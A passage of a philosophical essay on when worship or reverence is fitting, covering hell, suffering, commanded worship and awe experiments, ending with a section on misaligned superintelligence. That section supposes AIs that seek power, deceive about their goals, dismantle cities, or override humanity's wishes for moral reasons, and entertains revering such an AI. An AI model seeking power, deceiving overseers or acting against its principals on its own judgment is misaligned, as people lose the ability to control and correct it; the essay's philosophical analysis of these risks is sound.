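4. People who endorse an evil share in the fault.
5. Therefore, people who worship God and believe the doctrine share in the fault.

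Lewis does not think these worshippers are cruel. Many are compassionate, forgive their own enemies, and try to save unbelievers by persuading them to believe. But he says that in doing so they accept rules set by "the perpetrator", and think the torture will be justified if their friends do not comply. Someone who begs his neighbours to obey a dictator, to keep them out of the dictator's camps, may love them. But if he also thinks the dictator is right to have the camps, he has done something worse than give in to a threat.

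Many believers reject the first step. Lewis sketches a gentler afterlife in which we find out who we are and each go to a suitable place. People who find their greatest joy in adoring God go to him, and atheist philosophers perhaps enter an endless and brilliant seminar. A believer who expects something like this doesn't have to endorse divine torture. She does have to give up a doctrine that many churches have taught, but Leibniz, who believed in God, thought that some versions of it destroyed the love of God.

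Others keep the doctrine of hell but say that God does not inflict it, because the damned choose to live without him and he respects their choice. God would then be allowing harm rather than inflicting it, and Murphy's arguments might help there. But a man who refuses medicine because he thinks it is poison has not chosen to die of his illness, and people who reject God often do so because they are mistaken about what he is like. The reply works only for those who know what they are choosing and could not later change their minds for the better.

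A more traditional reply denies the second step by saying that an offence against an infinitely great being deserves infinite punishment. But even if the victim's greatness makes an offence worse, so does the offender's understanding of it, and no human being's understanding is infinite.

The third step seems open to a simpler objection, since we often admire people without approving of everything they did. A historian may admire Thomas Jefferson for the Declaration of Independence and condemn him for owning slaves. But this helps little if a believer thinks God is perfect, because she cannot disapprove of any of his acts. She has to say either that the punishment is right or that God does not carry it out. If she is sure it would be wrong, she can conclude that the doctrine does not come from God, as Quinn's believer does with a terrible command.

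Murphy's theory gives her some support. If punishing someone means intending their suffering, and that suffering is an evil, a perfect being could not punish anyone, even for a minute. A defender of hell would have to say that deserved suffering is not an evil. So Murphy's perfect being may ignore us, but it seems it could not be the perpetrator Lewis describes.

### Whether suffering makes worship wrong

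Even if there is no hell, one might think it wrong to worship a being that could end most of the world's misery but doesn't. Sherri Lynn Conklin and Nicole Hassoun take this argument seriously in *Worship and the problems of human evil and suffering*, but they reject its conclusion on the grounds that our own record is worse, so we are in no position to hold God in contempt.

Millions of people die every year from preventable causes linked to poverty, and we could have saved many of them. We also inflict harm directly, while God, if he gave us free will, mostly allows it. Conklin and Hassoun compare him to a parent whose grown-up child does something terrible. The parent may bear some responsibility, but less than the child. So if the world's suffering is a reason to reject God, it is a greater reason to reject ourselves. They argue that we should not reject ourselves, since people who accept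 themselves tend to be less depressed and prejudiced and to hold fewer irrational beliefs. They conclude that, to be consistent, we should accept God too, which means believing in him without judging him worthless or beyond redemption.

They consider the objection that an adult who watches a child hand cyanide to her friend is worse than the child. They answer that human beings are not like small children, because most of the time we are fully responsible for what we do. This reply is fair for war and theft, but much less so for disease. They point out that people make many natural disasters worse by where they build and how they govern, but nobody in the tenth century could have cured a baby with a malformed heart.

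The step from accepting ourselves to accepting God is also doubtful. A woman who caused a fatal car crash may have to forgive herself to go on living and look after her children. It does not follow that she must forgive the passenger who could have warned her but kept quiet, even if he was less to blame. Her reason for accepting herself is partly that she cannot get away from herself.

Conklin and Hassoun appeal to similar benefits to extend their argument from acceptance to worship. They take worship to involve at least honouring a being and regarding it as worth imitating in some ways. They cite studies that link religious belief with humility and self-forgiveness, but acknowledge that the studies do not establish causation and that the benefits vary. For example, some young gay and transgender people become more depressed in certain religious settings.

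In a note, Conklin and Hassoun ask whether their worshipper resembles a kidnapping victim who befriends her kidnapper so that he will treat her better. They answer that they are not advising anyone to worship God to make him kinder. That removes one motive, but the problem remains if the victim befriends him because friendship is good for her blood pressure. Both are incentive reasons, and they would be just as strong if God deserved nothing. At most, Conklin and Hassoun show that worship can be sensible in a world like ours. Their argument works better against contempt for God, since it is hypocritical to despise someone for a failing that we share and could correct.

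### Blaming and worshipping the same being

A more common attitude, between contempt and trust, is that of a believer who is angry with God but keeps praying. In a chapter of *Normative Aspects* (Segal and Lebens, 2025), part of a collection on the philosophy of worship, Robert Wallace asks whether one can blame and worship the same being. People certainly seem to do both. In Psalm 44, the singers tell God that they have kept his covenant and ask why he is asleep while their enemies slaughter them. Jews and Christians have used the psalm in worship for many centuries.

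It is harder to say whether both attitudes can be *fitting*. A daughter can blame her father for missing her wedding and still admire him more than anyone she knows, because she never thought he was faultless. But if it is fitting to blame God, he has done wrong and is not the perfect being that many theists worship. A believer convinced that God is perfect may still be angry at him, much as some people are afraid of flying even when they know the plane is safe. She can still worship him sincerely, but her belief in his perfection implies that her anger is a mistake.

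Another possibility is that the psalm's singers do not yet know whether to blame God. They accuse him as one might accuse a friend who has not turned up, partly to hear what happened. This kind of protest assumes that the friend has some commitment to keep, so it fits Murphy's account of covenants surprisingly well. On his view, we could wish that a perfect being had helped us even if it had promised us nothing, but we could blame it for staying away only if it had made us a promise.

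The English philosopher P. F. Strawson observed in 1962 that we resent people for indifference as well as ill will. If your neighbour sees that your house is on fire and goes back to her book, you will resent it, although she never wished you harm. Murphy has to say that this resentment would be out of place towards a perfect being that had made no promises, because its reasons differ from your neighbour's.

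### Good in itself, good to us and not ill-disposed

Believers often use "God is good" for three different claims. A being is good in itself if it has excellences that merit admiration, whatever it does for anyone. It is good to us if it acts for our welfare, either because it cares about our welfare or because it has bound itself to do so. It is merely not ill-disposed if it does not aim to harm us, which is also true of someone who is indifferent to us.

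A being can be good to us without being good in itself, like a gangster who pays his neighbours' rent but murders people elsewhere. Murphy holds that a perfect being must be good in itself and must not be ill-disposed, but that it is good to us only if it chooses to be. Lewis's God fails on all three counts in its treatment of the damned, so someone convinced by Lewis's argument could still think that Murphy's perfect being deserves worship.

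If worship is admiration for supreme excellence, it does not obviously require the being to be good to *us*. We could admire a perfectly good being that had spent eternity caring for creatures in some other universe and had never heard our prayers. It is much harder to admire one that hears them, could easily answer, and is not moved. This is less because we get nothing from it than because it seems to lack an excellence, since compassion is one of the qualities we most admire in anyone. Murphy must reply that compassion is an excellence only in creatures like us, and neither sovereignty nor the difference between God's position and ours is enough to make that convincing.

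Worship as devotion of one's whole life requires more, because it includes allegiance. Even if Wilson is right that a perfect being would be inclined to help us, other reasons could outweigh that inclination, so it is a weak basis for devoting one's life to that being. Someone who had proved that a perfect being exists would still need to find out whether it had promised her anything.

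## Whether threats, commands or overwhelming awe can make reverence fitting

A powerful enough being could make many people revere it even if it had promised them nothing and did not care about them. It could threaten or bribe them, order them to worship, alter their minds, or appear in such splendour that they bowed down. Any of these might make reverence more likely, and a threat or a bribe might make it prudent, but whether any of them could make it fitting is a separate question.

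### Threats and rewards

Some believers say that people should worship God because failing to worship is a sin and the punishment for sin is death. Bayne and Nagasawa call this the "big-stick strategy" and object that it leaves the connection between worship and our well-being a mystery. The punishment itself cannot explain what would justify God in punishing people who do not worship him, just as a parking fine gives drivers a reason not to park on a street without explaining what is wrong with parking there.

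A defender of such threats can say that they only enforce a duty that has some other basis, just as a council may fairly fine drivers who block a fire exit because blocking it is dangerous. That other basis would then explain why we should worship. The threat would add only an incentive, and the attitude it would make fitting is fear.

Bayne and Nagasawa find a gentler version more appealing, in which we ought to worship God for much the same reason that we ought to eat well and exercise. Many theists believe that God designed us to worship him and that we can find true happiness only by doing so. Augustine wrote that our hearts are restless until they rest in God.

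Bayne and Nagasawa make two objections. The first is that even if people need to worship something, as the spread of religion suggests, it does not follow that they need to worship God. The second is that someone who worships God in order to feel fulfilled seems to have the wrong motive, because she is thinking too much about herself. Similarly, if you have offended a friend, apologising may make you feel better, but you should do it to repair the friendship.

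A defender can fairly answer both objections. Perhaps we need God in particular, as the body needs food and not just something to chew. And a benefit does not have to be anyone's motive. Friendship, for example, mostly benefits people who care about their friends for their own sake. A believer could say the same about worship, and add that it fulfils us *because* God deserves it, since appreciating what is truly excellent is good for us.

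This answer removes the objection to the worshipper's motives, but fulfilment can then no longer be the ground of worship. If worship fulfils us because God deserves it, something other than our fulfilment must make him deserve it. If instead it fulfils us only because he designed us to need it, that need is no evidence of his merit. A demon with enough power could create people who were miserable unless they adored it. They would have an excellent reason to adore the demon, but that would not make it worthy of adoration.

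### Worship on command

Brown and Nagasawa (2005), in *I Can't Make You Worship Me*, imagine that John points a gun at Kate and orders her to worship him. Kate can sing his praises on command, but she worships him only if she praises him because she thinks he deserves it.

Brown and Nagasawa distinguish conforming to a command, which means doing what it says for any reason, from complying with it, which means doing so because it was commanded. Someone who keeps the sabbath to impress the neighbours conforms to God's command but does not comply. Kate could conform to John's order to worship him, because she might secretly have thought him praiseworthy already. But she cannot comply, since worship given because he ordered it would not be worship.

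They use this argument against the theory that our duties consist in what God commands. They think the theory must include a duty to *comply* with God's commands, since otherwise an atheist who did what God wanted by luck would be blameless. But nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and it is impossible to comply with a command to worship. So God cannot have commanded worship, and on this theory we have no duty to worship him. Choo mentions Christian Miller's proposed solution, which is that the theory could require people only to act for the reasons God had for giving the command.

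Brown and Nagasawa also deny that a command could be even one of several reasons for worship. Their claim is plausible for the attitude of worship but too strong for the acts that express it. Suppose a boy is grateful for his grandmother's present but too shy to say so until his mother tells him to thank her. The order is one of his reasons for thanking his grandmother, though not for being grateful, and his thanks are still sincere.

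The title of Sheikh's (2025) reply to Brown and Nagasawa, *To Obey is to Worship*, suggests another answer, that obeying God is itself a way of worshipping him. If so, a woman who kneels because God told her to is already worshipping. Brown and Nagasawa had already said that worship without the right motive would be an empty gesture, and that theists would hardly want a duty to make them. Obedience need not be empty, since people can obey out of love, but being ordered to obey does not produce that love.

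Choo considers how someone might extend Brown and Nagasawa's argument. If nobody can comply with a command to worship, a being that issues one either does not realise this, and so is not very wise, or realises it and gives a pointless order. Neither kind of being seems worthy of worship.

Choo replies that people often have other reasons for giving an order. Parents who tell their children to treat one another properly hope the order will help them do so out of love, not only because they were told. God might similarly command worship to encourage people to worship him for the right reasons.

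Nobody can feel awe or love at will, so Choo has to explain how a command could help. He suggests the command might apply only to people who already have reasons to respond, just as it makes sense to demand gratitude only from someone who believes she has received something. Like Maimonides, he also thinks people can come to worship indirectly. If someone orders you to trip accidentally, you can't do it deliberately, but you can ask a friend to cover the floor with obstacles and then try to cross it. Similarly, a person who wants to worship can keep a record of what God has done for her.

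Choo also discusses a case from the philosopher Martijn Blaauw. A religious man who has never thought of worshipping God reads in the Bible that he must. He thinks and prays about it for a few days, decides that God is worthy, and begins to worship. Choo says the man seems to comply with the command. But the command prompted him to reflect, as with Maimonides' student, and he worships because he concluded that God is worthy. Brown and Nagasawa could therefore say that he only conforms to the command.

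### Whether demanding worship is egotistical

Some philosophers think that a demand for worship counts against whoever makes it. Choo imagines discovering that Mother Teresa, whom you had admired for her good works, has been ordering people to praise her. You would probably think less of her. Similarly, if a being that commands worship must be egotistical, and an egotistical being cannot be worthy of worship, then no being that commands worship is worthy of it. Benjamin Franklin, whom Choo quotes, wrote that God does not require our worship and is "infinitely above it".

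The Christian philosopher Paul Copan replies that pride is thinking too highly of oneself, which a supremely great being could hardly do. Unlike God, Mother Teresa would be asking for more than she deserved if she demanded worship. Choo finds this reply incomplete because there are other kinds of pride. For example, a chess champion who reminds everyone at dinner that she is the champion is telling the truth, but she is still too concerned with what people think of her.

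Choo thinks that whether such a demand is egotistical depends on its motive, and that a worthy being could have better motives than egotism. It might command worship because worship is good for the worshippers. He cites a saying in the Islamic tradition in which God tells his servants that they can neither harm nor benefit him. It might also want a closer relationship with them. People tend to take their family for granted if they never stop to think about what their family does for them, which is one reason to have birthdays and Mother's Day. Choo also quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought that praise completes our enjoyment of a thing, and that it is frustrating to hear a good joke and have nobody to share it with. On Lewis's view, God's command to worship is an invitation to enjoy him.

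These benefits could not show that God deserves worship, but Choo offers them only to explain why God would *command* it.

His evidence for the benefits is mixed. He relies partly on a 2018 study by Jennifer Stellar and colleagues in which awe made people humbler. FORRT's *Awe and humility*, which tracks replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, and it failed. *Complex effects of awe on meaning in life and true self-knowledge* (Cavallaro, Church and colleagues, 2025) found that awe made people feel smaller, and that people who felt smaller tended to find less meaning in their lives. In any case, people can get the benefits of awe from mountains. The appeal to a relationship with God is better, since admiring mountains can't bring anyone closer to God.

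Choo shows that a worthy being could command worship, but a vain one would be at least as likely to. So a demand for worship may still be some evidence of vanity, though not proof. The evidence is stronger if the demand comes with a threat. A vain being might be content with the kind of worship that Kate gives John at gunpoint, but a being that wanted worship for the worshippers' sake would have little reason to want it, because it would not bring her closer to him or help her enjoy him.

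### Altered minds

A sufficiently powerful being could reach into Kate's mind and make her adore it without needing a gun. Brown and Nagasawa say that reluctant worship is logically impossible, but Kate would no longer be reluctant. The philosopher Aaron Smuts argues in *The power to make others worship* (2011) that the idea of making someone worship is perfectly coherent, and compares it to using a potion to make someone fall in love. He thinks the worship would be real but inauthentic, and that forcing it on someone would violate their autonomy. He concludes that no being worthy of worship could use such a power, because using it would make the being unworthy.

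Smuts also holds that forced worship would be unfitting. This is harder to accept if fittingness depends only on whether the object merits the attitude. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, a magic flower makes Titania dote on a weaver with a donkey's head, and makes Demetrius love Helena, who has long been devoted to him. Titania's love is absurd because of what she loves, but Helena may well deserve Demetrius's love. His love is flawed because he does not love her *because* she deserves it, and would love the weaver just as much if he had seen him first.

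Smuts's claim about the being that uses the potion is more convincing. Someone who drugs another person into loving him wrongs her, even if he was already lovable, and that is a reason to think less of him. This argument assumes that a being must be good to deserve worship. Someone who thinks supreme power is enough could reply that control over people's minds is one more power to admire.

Some changes to a person's mind, unlike Titania's love potion, help them recognize what is good. Depression can leave people unable to admire anything, and a doctor who cures a depressed man may make him able to enjoy music again. Many Christians believe that God changes people's hearts in a similar way, so that they can see a goodness they had missed. Whether this counts as forcing them depends on whether they can still respond to what they learn. The cured man can tell good music from bad and will stop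 enjoying a concert if the orchestra plays badly, whereas Titania would go on doting on the weaver whatever he did. If a being made people revere it regardless of what they learned about it, their reverence would be no evidence of its merits.

### Experiments on awe

The last method overwhelms people but leaves their minds intact. *Awe and the Experience of the Sublime* (Arcangeli, Sperduti and colleagues, 2020) describes awe as a mixture of pleasant feelings, fear and a sense of being small or insignificant. Since humility is part of reverence, awe could plausibly lead to reverence sometimes. Psychologists have tested the related idea that awe makes people more likely to believe in supernatural beings.

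*Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (2014), by Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham, reports five experiments, each with 76 to 120 participants, on whether awe leads people to see agents behind events. In the first, participants watched sweeping scenery from the BBC series *Planet Earth*, comic clips of animals, or an old television interview. The scenery group expressed more belief that supernatural forces control events. In other experiments, awe made people more likely to think that a human had produced random strings of numbers. The researchers concluded that awe makes uncertainty harder to tolerate, so people look for an agent behind what they see. In PsyPost's *Experiencing awe increases belief in the supernatural*, Valdesolo explains that they were reversing the usual idea that a supernatural presence causes awe.

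These results have not held up well. In *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) tested awe's effect on supernatural belief in four experiments. Three used similar methods, and the fourth used Valdesolo and Graham's own videos with two and a half times as many participants as their first experiment. The table gives each group's average rating of supernatural belief.

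| How the researchers produced awe | Participants | Awe group | Active comparison group | Neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of Yosemite | 625 | 4.75 | 4.69 | 4.60 |
| Writing about an experience of awe in nature | 570 | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.50 |
| Virtual reality, rising from a building into space | 91 | 5.05 | 4.70 | 4.98 |
| The original *Planet Earth* video | 300 | 4.75 | 4.39 | 3.99 |

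The awe groups reported more awe than the neutral groups in all four experiments, but in the first three the two groups' beliefs were almost the same. In the fourth, people who watched the scenery scored higher than those who watched the interview, by a margin that chance would produce about three times in a hundred. They did not score significantly higher than those who watched the comic animals, and the three groups did not differ significantly in belief in God. An earlier replication with about 300 participants, which Valdesolo himself helped run in person, also failed to reproduce the original results.

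There are also doubts about the idea that believers detect agents too easily. *I see moving people* asked participants to spot human figures in noisy patterns of moving dots. It found no direct link between supernatural belief and seeing figures that were not there. Adding noise mostly made people miss figures that were present.

Awe may still change what people believe, despite the failed replications. Graziosi and colleagues point out that a short video may produce very little awe, and a four-minute video of Yosemite is very different from what Job heard out of the whirlwind. Participants who reported more awe tended to score higher on several outcomes, but this could be because religious people feel awe more easily, or because some other trait increases both.

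One effect did replicate. Graziosi and colleagues asked 188 people to recall a natural scene that had filled them with awe, an achievement they were proud of, or something ordinary they had done. Those who recalled the scene agreed more strongly that they had felt "the presence of something greater than myself". A worshipper might say something similar, but recalling a natural scene was enough to produce this feeling.

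In 2017 Amie Gordon and colleagues distinguished threat-based awe from the more pleasant kind. *Strengthened social ties in disasters* compared 244 experiences of threatening awe with 242 of positive awe. Nature, including natural disasters, accounted for 184 of the threatening experiences. Religion accounted for only 8 of them, and for 18 of the positive ones. The numbers for religion are small, but the study suggests that people often feel frightened awe at things few people would worship. The paper's title links threatening awe to powerlessness, which anyone might feel in an earthquake.

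Awe may also affect how people feel about things that did not cause it. PsyPost's *Experiencing awe can deepen our psychological connection to social groups* describes experiments in which students who recalled something awe-inspiring identified more closely with their university than those who recalled an everyday event. In some of the experiments, awe at nature strengthened people's attachment to their nation. The effects were moderate, roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation, and given the record of other awe experiments it would be sensible to wait for replications. If the effects are real, a ruler could gain devotion from awe he did not inspire, for example by holding rallies at an impressive natural site.

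### Whether the feeling of reverence is evidence

A feeling can be evidence about its object even if nobody can say exactly what prompted it. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before the instruments show a problem, and a good doctor will take her unease seriously. Similarly, a former student who reveres a teacher may be responding to a hundred small acts of honesty that the student no longer remembers. A psychologist's explanation of this reverence would not be a reason to dismiss it, because the explanation would include the teacher's honesty, which is what makes the reverence fitting.

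Explaining what caused someone's reverence undermines it when the same cause would have produced reverence for an unworthy being just as easily. Suppose a being could appear in such glory that nine people in ten would kneel, whether it was kind or cruel. If you knelt, you would have learned that it was magnificent, but you would be no surer whether it was kind. Awe would be fitting, but the display would give you no reason for the respect that reverence adds to awe, unless magnificence alone deserves that respect.

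Kant thought that admiration needs calm, so it may help to wait until the display is over and more is known about how the being behaves, and then ask whether one still reveres it. But even lasting reverence is weaker evidence than the nurse's unease. The doctor trusts the nurse because he has often checked her patients and found that she was right. Nobody can check in the same way how often the gods people revere are worthy, because there are no gods whose merits are already known.

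## Whether a misaligned superintelligence could deserve reverence

We can describe a powerful being in advance and ask what it would deserve, although nobody can test people's reverence against gods of known merit. A useful example is a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with aims that its makers did not intend and that are not guided by human good.

Such an AI could treat us in very different ways. One might be hostile and want people to suffer. Another might be indifferent to us and take cities apart for materials so that it can calculate as many digits of pi as possible. A third, the keeper, might need millions of calm, healthy people for an experiment lasting centuries, and so feed, house and entertain them very well. The table compares the three on the main proposed grounds for worship.

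| | Hostile | Indifferent | Keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has vast power over us | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Made us | No | No | No, though it might breed later generations |
| Aims to harm us | Yes | No | No |
| Acts for our welfare | No | No | Only as a means |
| Is supremely excellent | No | No | No |

### Power that people made

All three AIs would have vast but finite power, since they would run on machines that need electricity. People would also have made them. Geach defended power-worship only for an almighty being that made us and keeps us in existence, so his argument does not apply to them. People who rebelled against such an AI would not owe it their strength or their minds, so they would be more like Prometheus than like the axe, even if they were sure to lose.

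The keeper would come closer to meeting Geach's conditions if it copied people's minds into its own computers. A person's thoughts of rebellion would then depend on the keeper from moment to moment. But the keeper would depend on its power supply in much the same way, so it would still not be almighty.

Hobbes's argument implies that if nobody could resist the AI, it would do no wrong in ruling us, but it would not follow that anyone had to honour it.

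We could also infer little about the AI's character from its power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for a very wide range of final goals, the things agents want for their own sake. Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's final goals by supposing that they are random, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the one the agent prefers.

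A simple example shows why such an agent would tend to seek power. Suppose it has to choose between two doors. Behind the first, it can choose among three outcomes, and behind the second, it can bring about only one other outcome. If its preferences are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will choose the first door three times out of four, and we can predict this without knowing what it wants.

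Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face, so the idea of convergent goals is often less useful for prediction than people hope. He thinks it is more useful for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. Those are the agents people would be most tempted to revere. But if kind and cruel agents would both have reason to seek such power, having it is no evidence that an agent is kind.

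### Makers and the things they make

We would not owe an AI our existence, because we would have made it. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, asks whether an artificial general intelligence, meaning a future system far beyond today's language models, would owe *us* worship. If we think it would not, this is some evidence that being created by God does not give people a duty to worship him. But if we are sure that we owe God worship as our creator, we may have to accept that the AI would owe worship to us.

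Few people would accept that. If engineers ordered their program to adore them, we would think they were insane. But a theist like Swinburne could reply that an AI's makers are ordinary people and deserve only thanks, while a supremely great creator deserves much more. Brecka's comparison therefore counts against the view that creation is enough by itself to make worship a duty, but not against the view that creation is part of the reason.

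Brecka also considers what creators owe their creations. If we had a duty to promote the welfare of an AI we created, it would be harder to see why God has no duty to promote ours, and the problem of evil would get worse. If God has no such duty, as Mark Murphy's account of perfection allows, then perhaps we would have none towards the AI. But Murphy relied on God's perfection and sovereignty, which human creators lack, so they might well have duties that God does not.

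The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place. It warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak. It also quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man is better than the idols he makes because he has been alive and they never have. The note concludes that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity.

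The argument from the Book of Wisdom is good against statues but weaker against a being that can think better than its makers, since parents sometimes raise children who are wiser and kinder than they are. If the AI were conscious, it also might not be lifeless in the sense that matters. Its human origin shows that it is not the source of everything else, which rules out worship for those who think that only such a source deserves it, but does not rule out lesser kinds of honour.

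If the keeper bred new generations of people, it would have made them at least as much as parents make their children. But gratitude usually responds to goodwill, and the keeper has none. A farmer breeds cows and feeds them well so that they will give milk, and it would be strange to expect the cows to be grateful if they understood why.

### Whether greater intelligence would bring better aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we cannot rely on a being much more intelligent than we are to be morally better too. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A being could have far more of this skill than any human and still want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

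Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers believe that there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. If so, a superintelligence might discover these truths and become good. David Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, which would block this argument. Bostrom says his orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's view. The AI might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty people need to understand morality fully.

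Bostrom compares this AI to an imaginary man described by Derek Parfit. The man cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence isn't separate from values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. On this account, evolved intelligence always comes with values, and stories about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. But even if this is right, these values concern what the organism itself needs, and they may not help others, just as a tiger's values don't help the deer it hunts.

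*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that advanced AI would have terrible aims. Many examples of AI learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems, such as one that collects keys and ignores the chests the keys are supposed to open. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This is good evidence that a superintelligence would understand what we wanted, but weaker evidence that it would care, since a swindler also understands what his victims want. The paper also acknowledges that an AI with bad goals might have reason to deceive us about them.

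Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to give AI the goals we want. But the possibility of a brilliant mind with cruel or trivial aims is enough to affect what reverence could be based on, because it means a mind's brilliance does not show that its aims deserve respect.

### An AI that disobeys us could be good

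People often call an AI misaligned just because its aims are not the ones its makers intended. In this looser sense, a misaligned AI could be good. Suppose a dictator has engineers build an AI to hunt down dissidents, but it comes to care about the dissidents and helps them escape. The dictator would consider it a failure, but it would be morally better than an AI that obeyed him.

An impartially good AI might even thwart most of humanity. If it thought an animal's pain mattered as much as similar pain in a human, it might close every slaughterhouse, despite the wishes of people who eat meat. If it were also much wiser than we are, it could deserve reverence, as a saint can. Worship would require more. When John falls down to worship an angel in Revelation, the angel tells him to worship God instead.

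The question is harder if a superintelligence is right about what matters and concludes that we don't. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* discusses the Kantian view that rational beings will come to want the same things as they learn more. The essay calls the optimistic expectation that they would end up wanting to be kind to us "illicitly anthropocentric". Superintelligences might discover a cosmic purpose, or a God, to which human beings were irrelevant. They might then reluctantly set us aside, even if their makers had designed them to be friendly.

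Like Murphy's perfect being, such an AI might be excellent without being benevolent towards us. But we could not infer from its intelligence alone that it was right about our unimportance. Most of us are more certain that a child's agony matters than we could be of any argument that it does not. If the AI could explain its reasons, we might change our minds. Until it did, its claim to serve a higher purpose would give us no more reason for reverence than the same claim from a human ruler.

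With the keeper, people might make the opposite mistake of thinking it good because they were comfortable. A zoo can look after its animals very well in order to sell tickets. Care and good management lead to different treatment only when the manager's interests change, for example if the keeper found that it could run its experiment on sedated people. A patient impostor behaves just like a friend, so even after centuries of comfort, people might know little about what the keeper would do then.

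The keeper might still earn people's allegiance. Bostrom points out that an agent may have reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal, and to let others verify this, because they will then be more willing to deal with it. If the keeper promised never to harm anyone and people could verify that it was sincere, they might reasonably take its side without admiring it.

### Reverence for AI and for the makers of simulations

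In *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, McArthur (2023) predicted that people would soon begin to worship AI. He thought chatbots already had several traits associated with gods: they seem to know almost everything, create art almost instantly, feel no hunger or pain, guide anyone who asks, and never die. He also believed they inspire awe, which he saw as the foundation of much religious experience. If a billion people used chatbots and only 0.05% of them thought AI worthy of worship, there would be 500,000 worshippers, about as many as Scientology has.

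A chatbot might also ask for worship. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and wanted him to leave his wife. McArthur attributes this to the romantic stories in the chatbot's training data, and notes that chatbots have also learned from stories in which prophets and gods seek followers. If he is right, a chatbot might demand worship because of those stories, so the demand might not be evidence that the chatbot is vain, let alone that it deserves worship.

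McArthur argues that AI religions should have the same legal protection as other religions and could be a valuable source of meaning. He also warns that the companies that own the chatbots could exploit believers, for example by persuading them to buy products or vote for certain candidates. The case for legal protection does not depend on whether AI deserves worship, because liberal states protect religions that contradict one another without first deciding which gods are worthy. The comfort and meaning that believers find in AI are reasons to let them worship it, but not evidence that it deserves worship. McArthur leaves aside the question of a real superintelligence because he thinks it is too uncertain.

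In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Gregory Kaebnick explains that Pope Leo XIV, in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), regards AI as neither inherently evil nor morally neutral, and considers treating it as a replacement for God a form of idolatry. A founder of AGI House, where software developers live together, was unimpressed, and told the *New York Times* that AI would achieve what many religions say their gods can achieve. He described it as at least "something analogous to the Second Coming".

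Kaebnick responds by adapting Plato's question in the *Euthyphro*, asking whether things would be good because AI chose them or whether AI would choose them because they were good. Many believers think the original question offers a false choice, because they see God and goodness as inseparable. Kaebnick argues that nobody could say this about AI, since we can easily imagine it choosing to enslave or destroy us. Its choices would not make anything good, and we have no reason to assume it would choose what is good.

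Kaebnick also distinguishes the claim that AI is unstoppable from the claim that we should celebrate it. If AI were unstoppable, he says, the best response might be to "run for the hills". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a power we cannot resist must deserve honour. Kaebnick agrees with the Pope that we need to regulate AI, and thinks we would need to even if AI were God.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that no possible being is worthy of worship. In his book *Reality+* (2022), he takes seriously the possibility that our world is a computer simulation. Whoever ran it would be our creator and would know and control almost everything in it. In a passage quoted in *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, Chalmers says that this simulator would not be a god even if she were all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good, because she would not be worthy of worship.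 If the God of Abraham existed, Chalmers would respect and admire him and might be in awe of him, but would not feel bound to worship him.

The article mainly objects that Chalmers relies on an intuition without arguing for it, though Rachels did argue for the same conclusion. Chalmers also infers too quickly that God would not be *worthy* of worship from not feeling *bound* to worship God, as the example of Michelangelo's *David* shows.

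The article also suggests that we owe a being respect, admiration and awe in proportion to its power, knowledge and goodness, so an infinitely great God might deserve them infinitely. This gives us little reason to revere a misaligned superintelligence, because it has no goodness to respect, and the more power and knowledge it had, the more harm its cruelty could do.

If we live in a simulation, its makers need not be good either. Schwitzgebel, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, puts the chance that we live in one at between 0.1% and 1%, and thinks the world's evils would then reflect its makers' cruelty or callous disregard. Such makers would have a better claim to our worship than any AI we could build, because they would have created us and could switch us off. But if they let children suffer because they did not care, it is hard to see why we should revere them.

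### Awe, caution and moral respect

Attitudes other than reverence could be fitting towards a misaligned superintelligence. Awe would suit its abilities, and someone could feel it while helping to evacuate a city that the AI was about to dismantle. Narrow admiration could be fitting too. If a misaligned AI that calculates pi found a beautiful proof along the way, the proof would deserve mathematicians' admiration. Some humility would also be appropriate, since we would be wrong to think we were as clever as the AI.

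Reverence also requires deep respect, and none of the three AIs has given us a reason to respect it deeply. The officer who reveres the enemy's commander does not seem to be a counterexample. We would expect her to lose that reverence if she learned that he was fighting only to get more prisoners to torture, even if she still admired his tactics.

It would be fitting to fear the hostile AI and the indifferent one, because both are dangerous. The keeper calls for caution, since people are safe with it only as long as it needs them. Caution would also make sense before anyone knew an AI's aims, because people can reasonably withhold trust without proof that those aims are bad.

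Finally, we might owe the AI moral respect, which means treating it as a being whose interests matter. In *David Chalmers on Reality+*, a Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers says that consciousness matters most for moral status, and that AIs conscious like us would matter as much as we do. He thinks any system that behaves at a human level is probably conscious, but admits he could be wrong. He also suggests that intelligence or reasoning might carry some moral weight without consciousness, though he would rather kill a non-conscious being than a conscious one.

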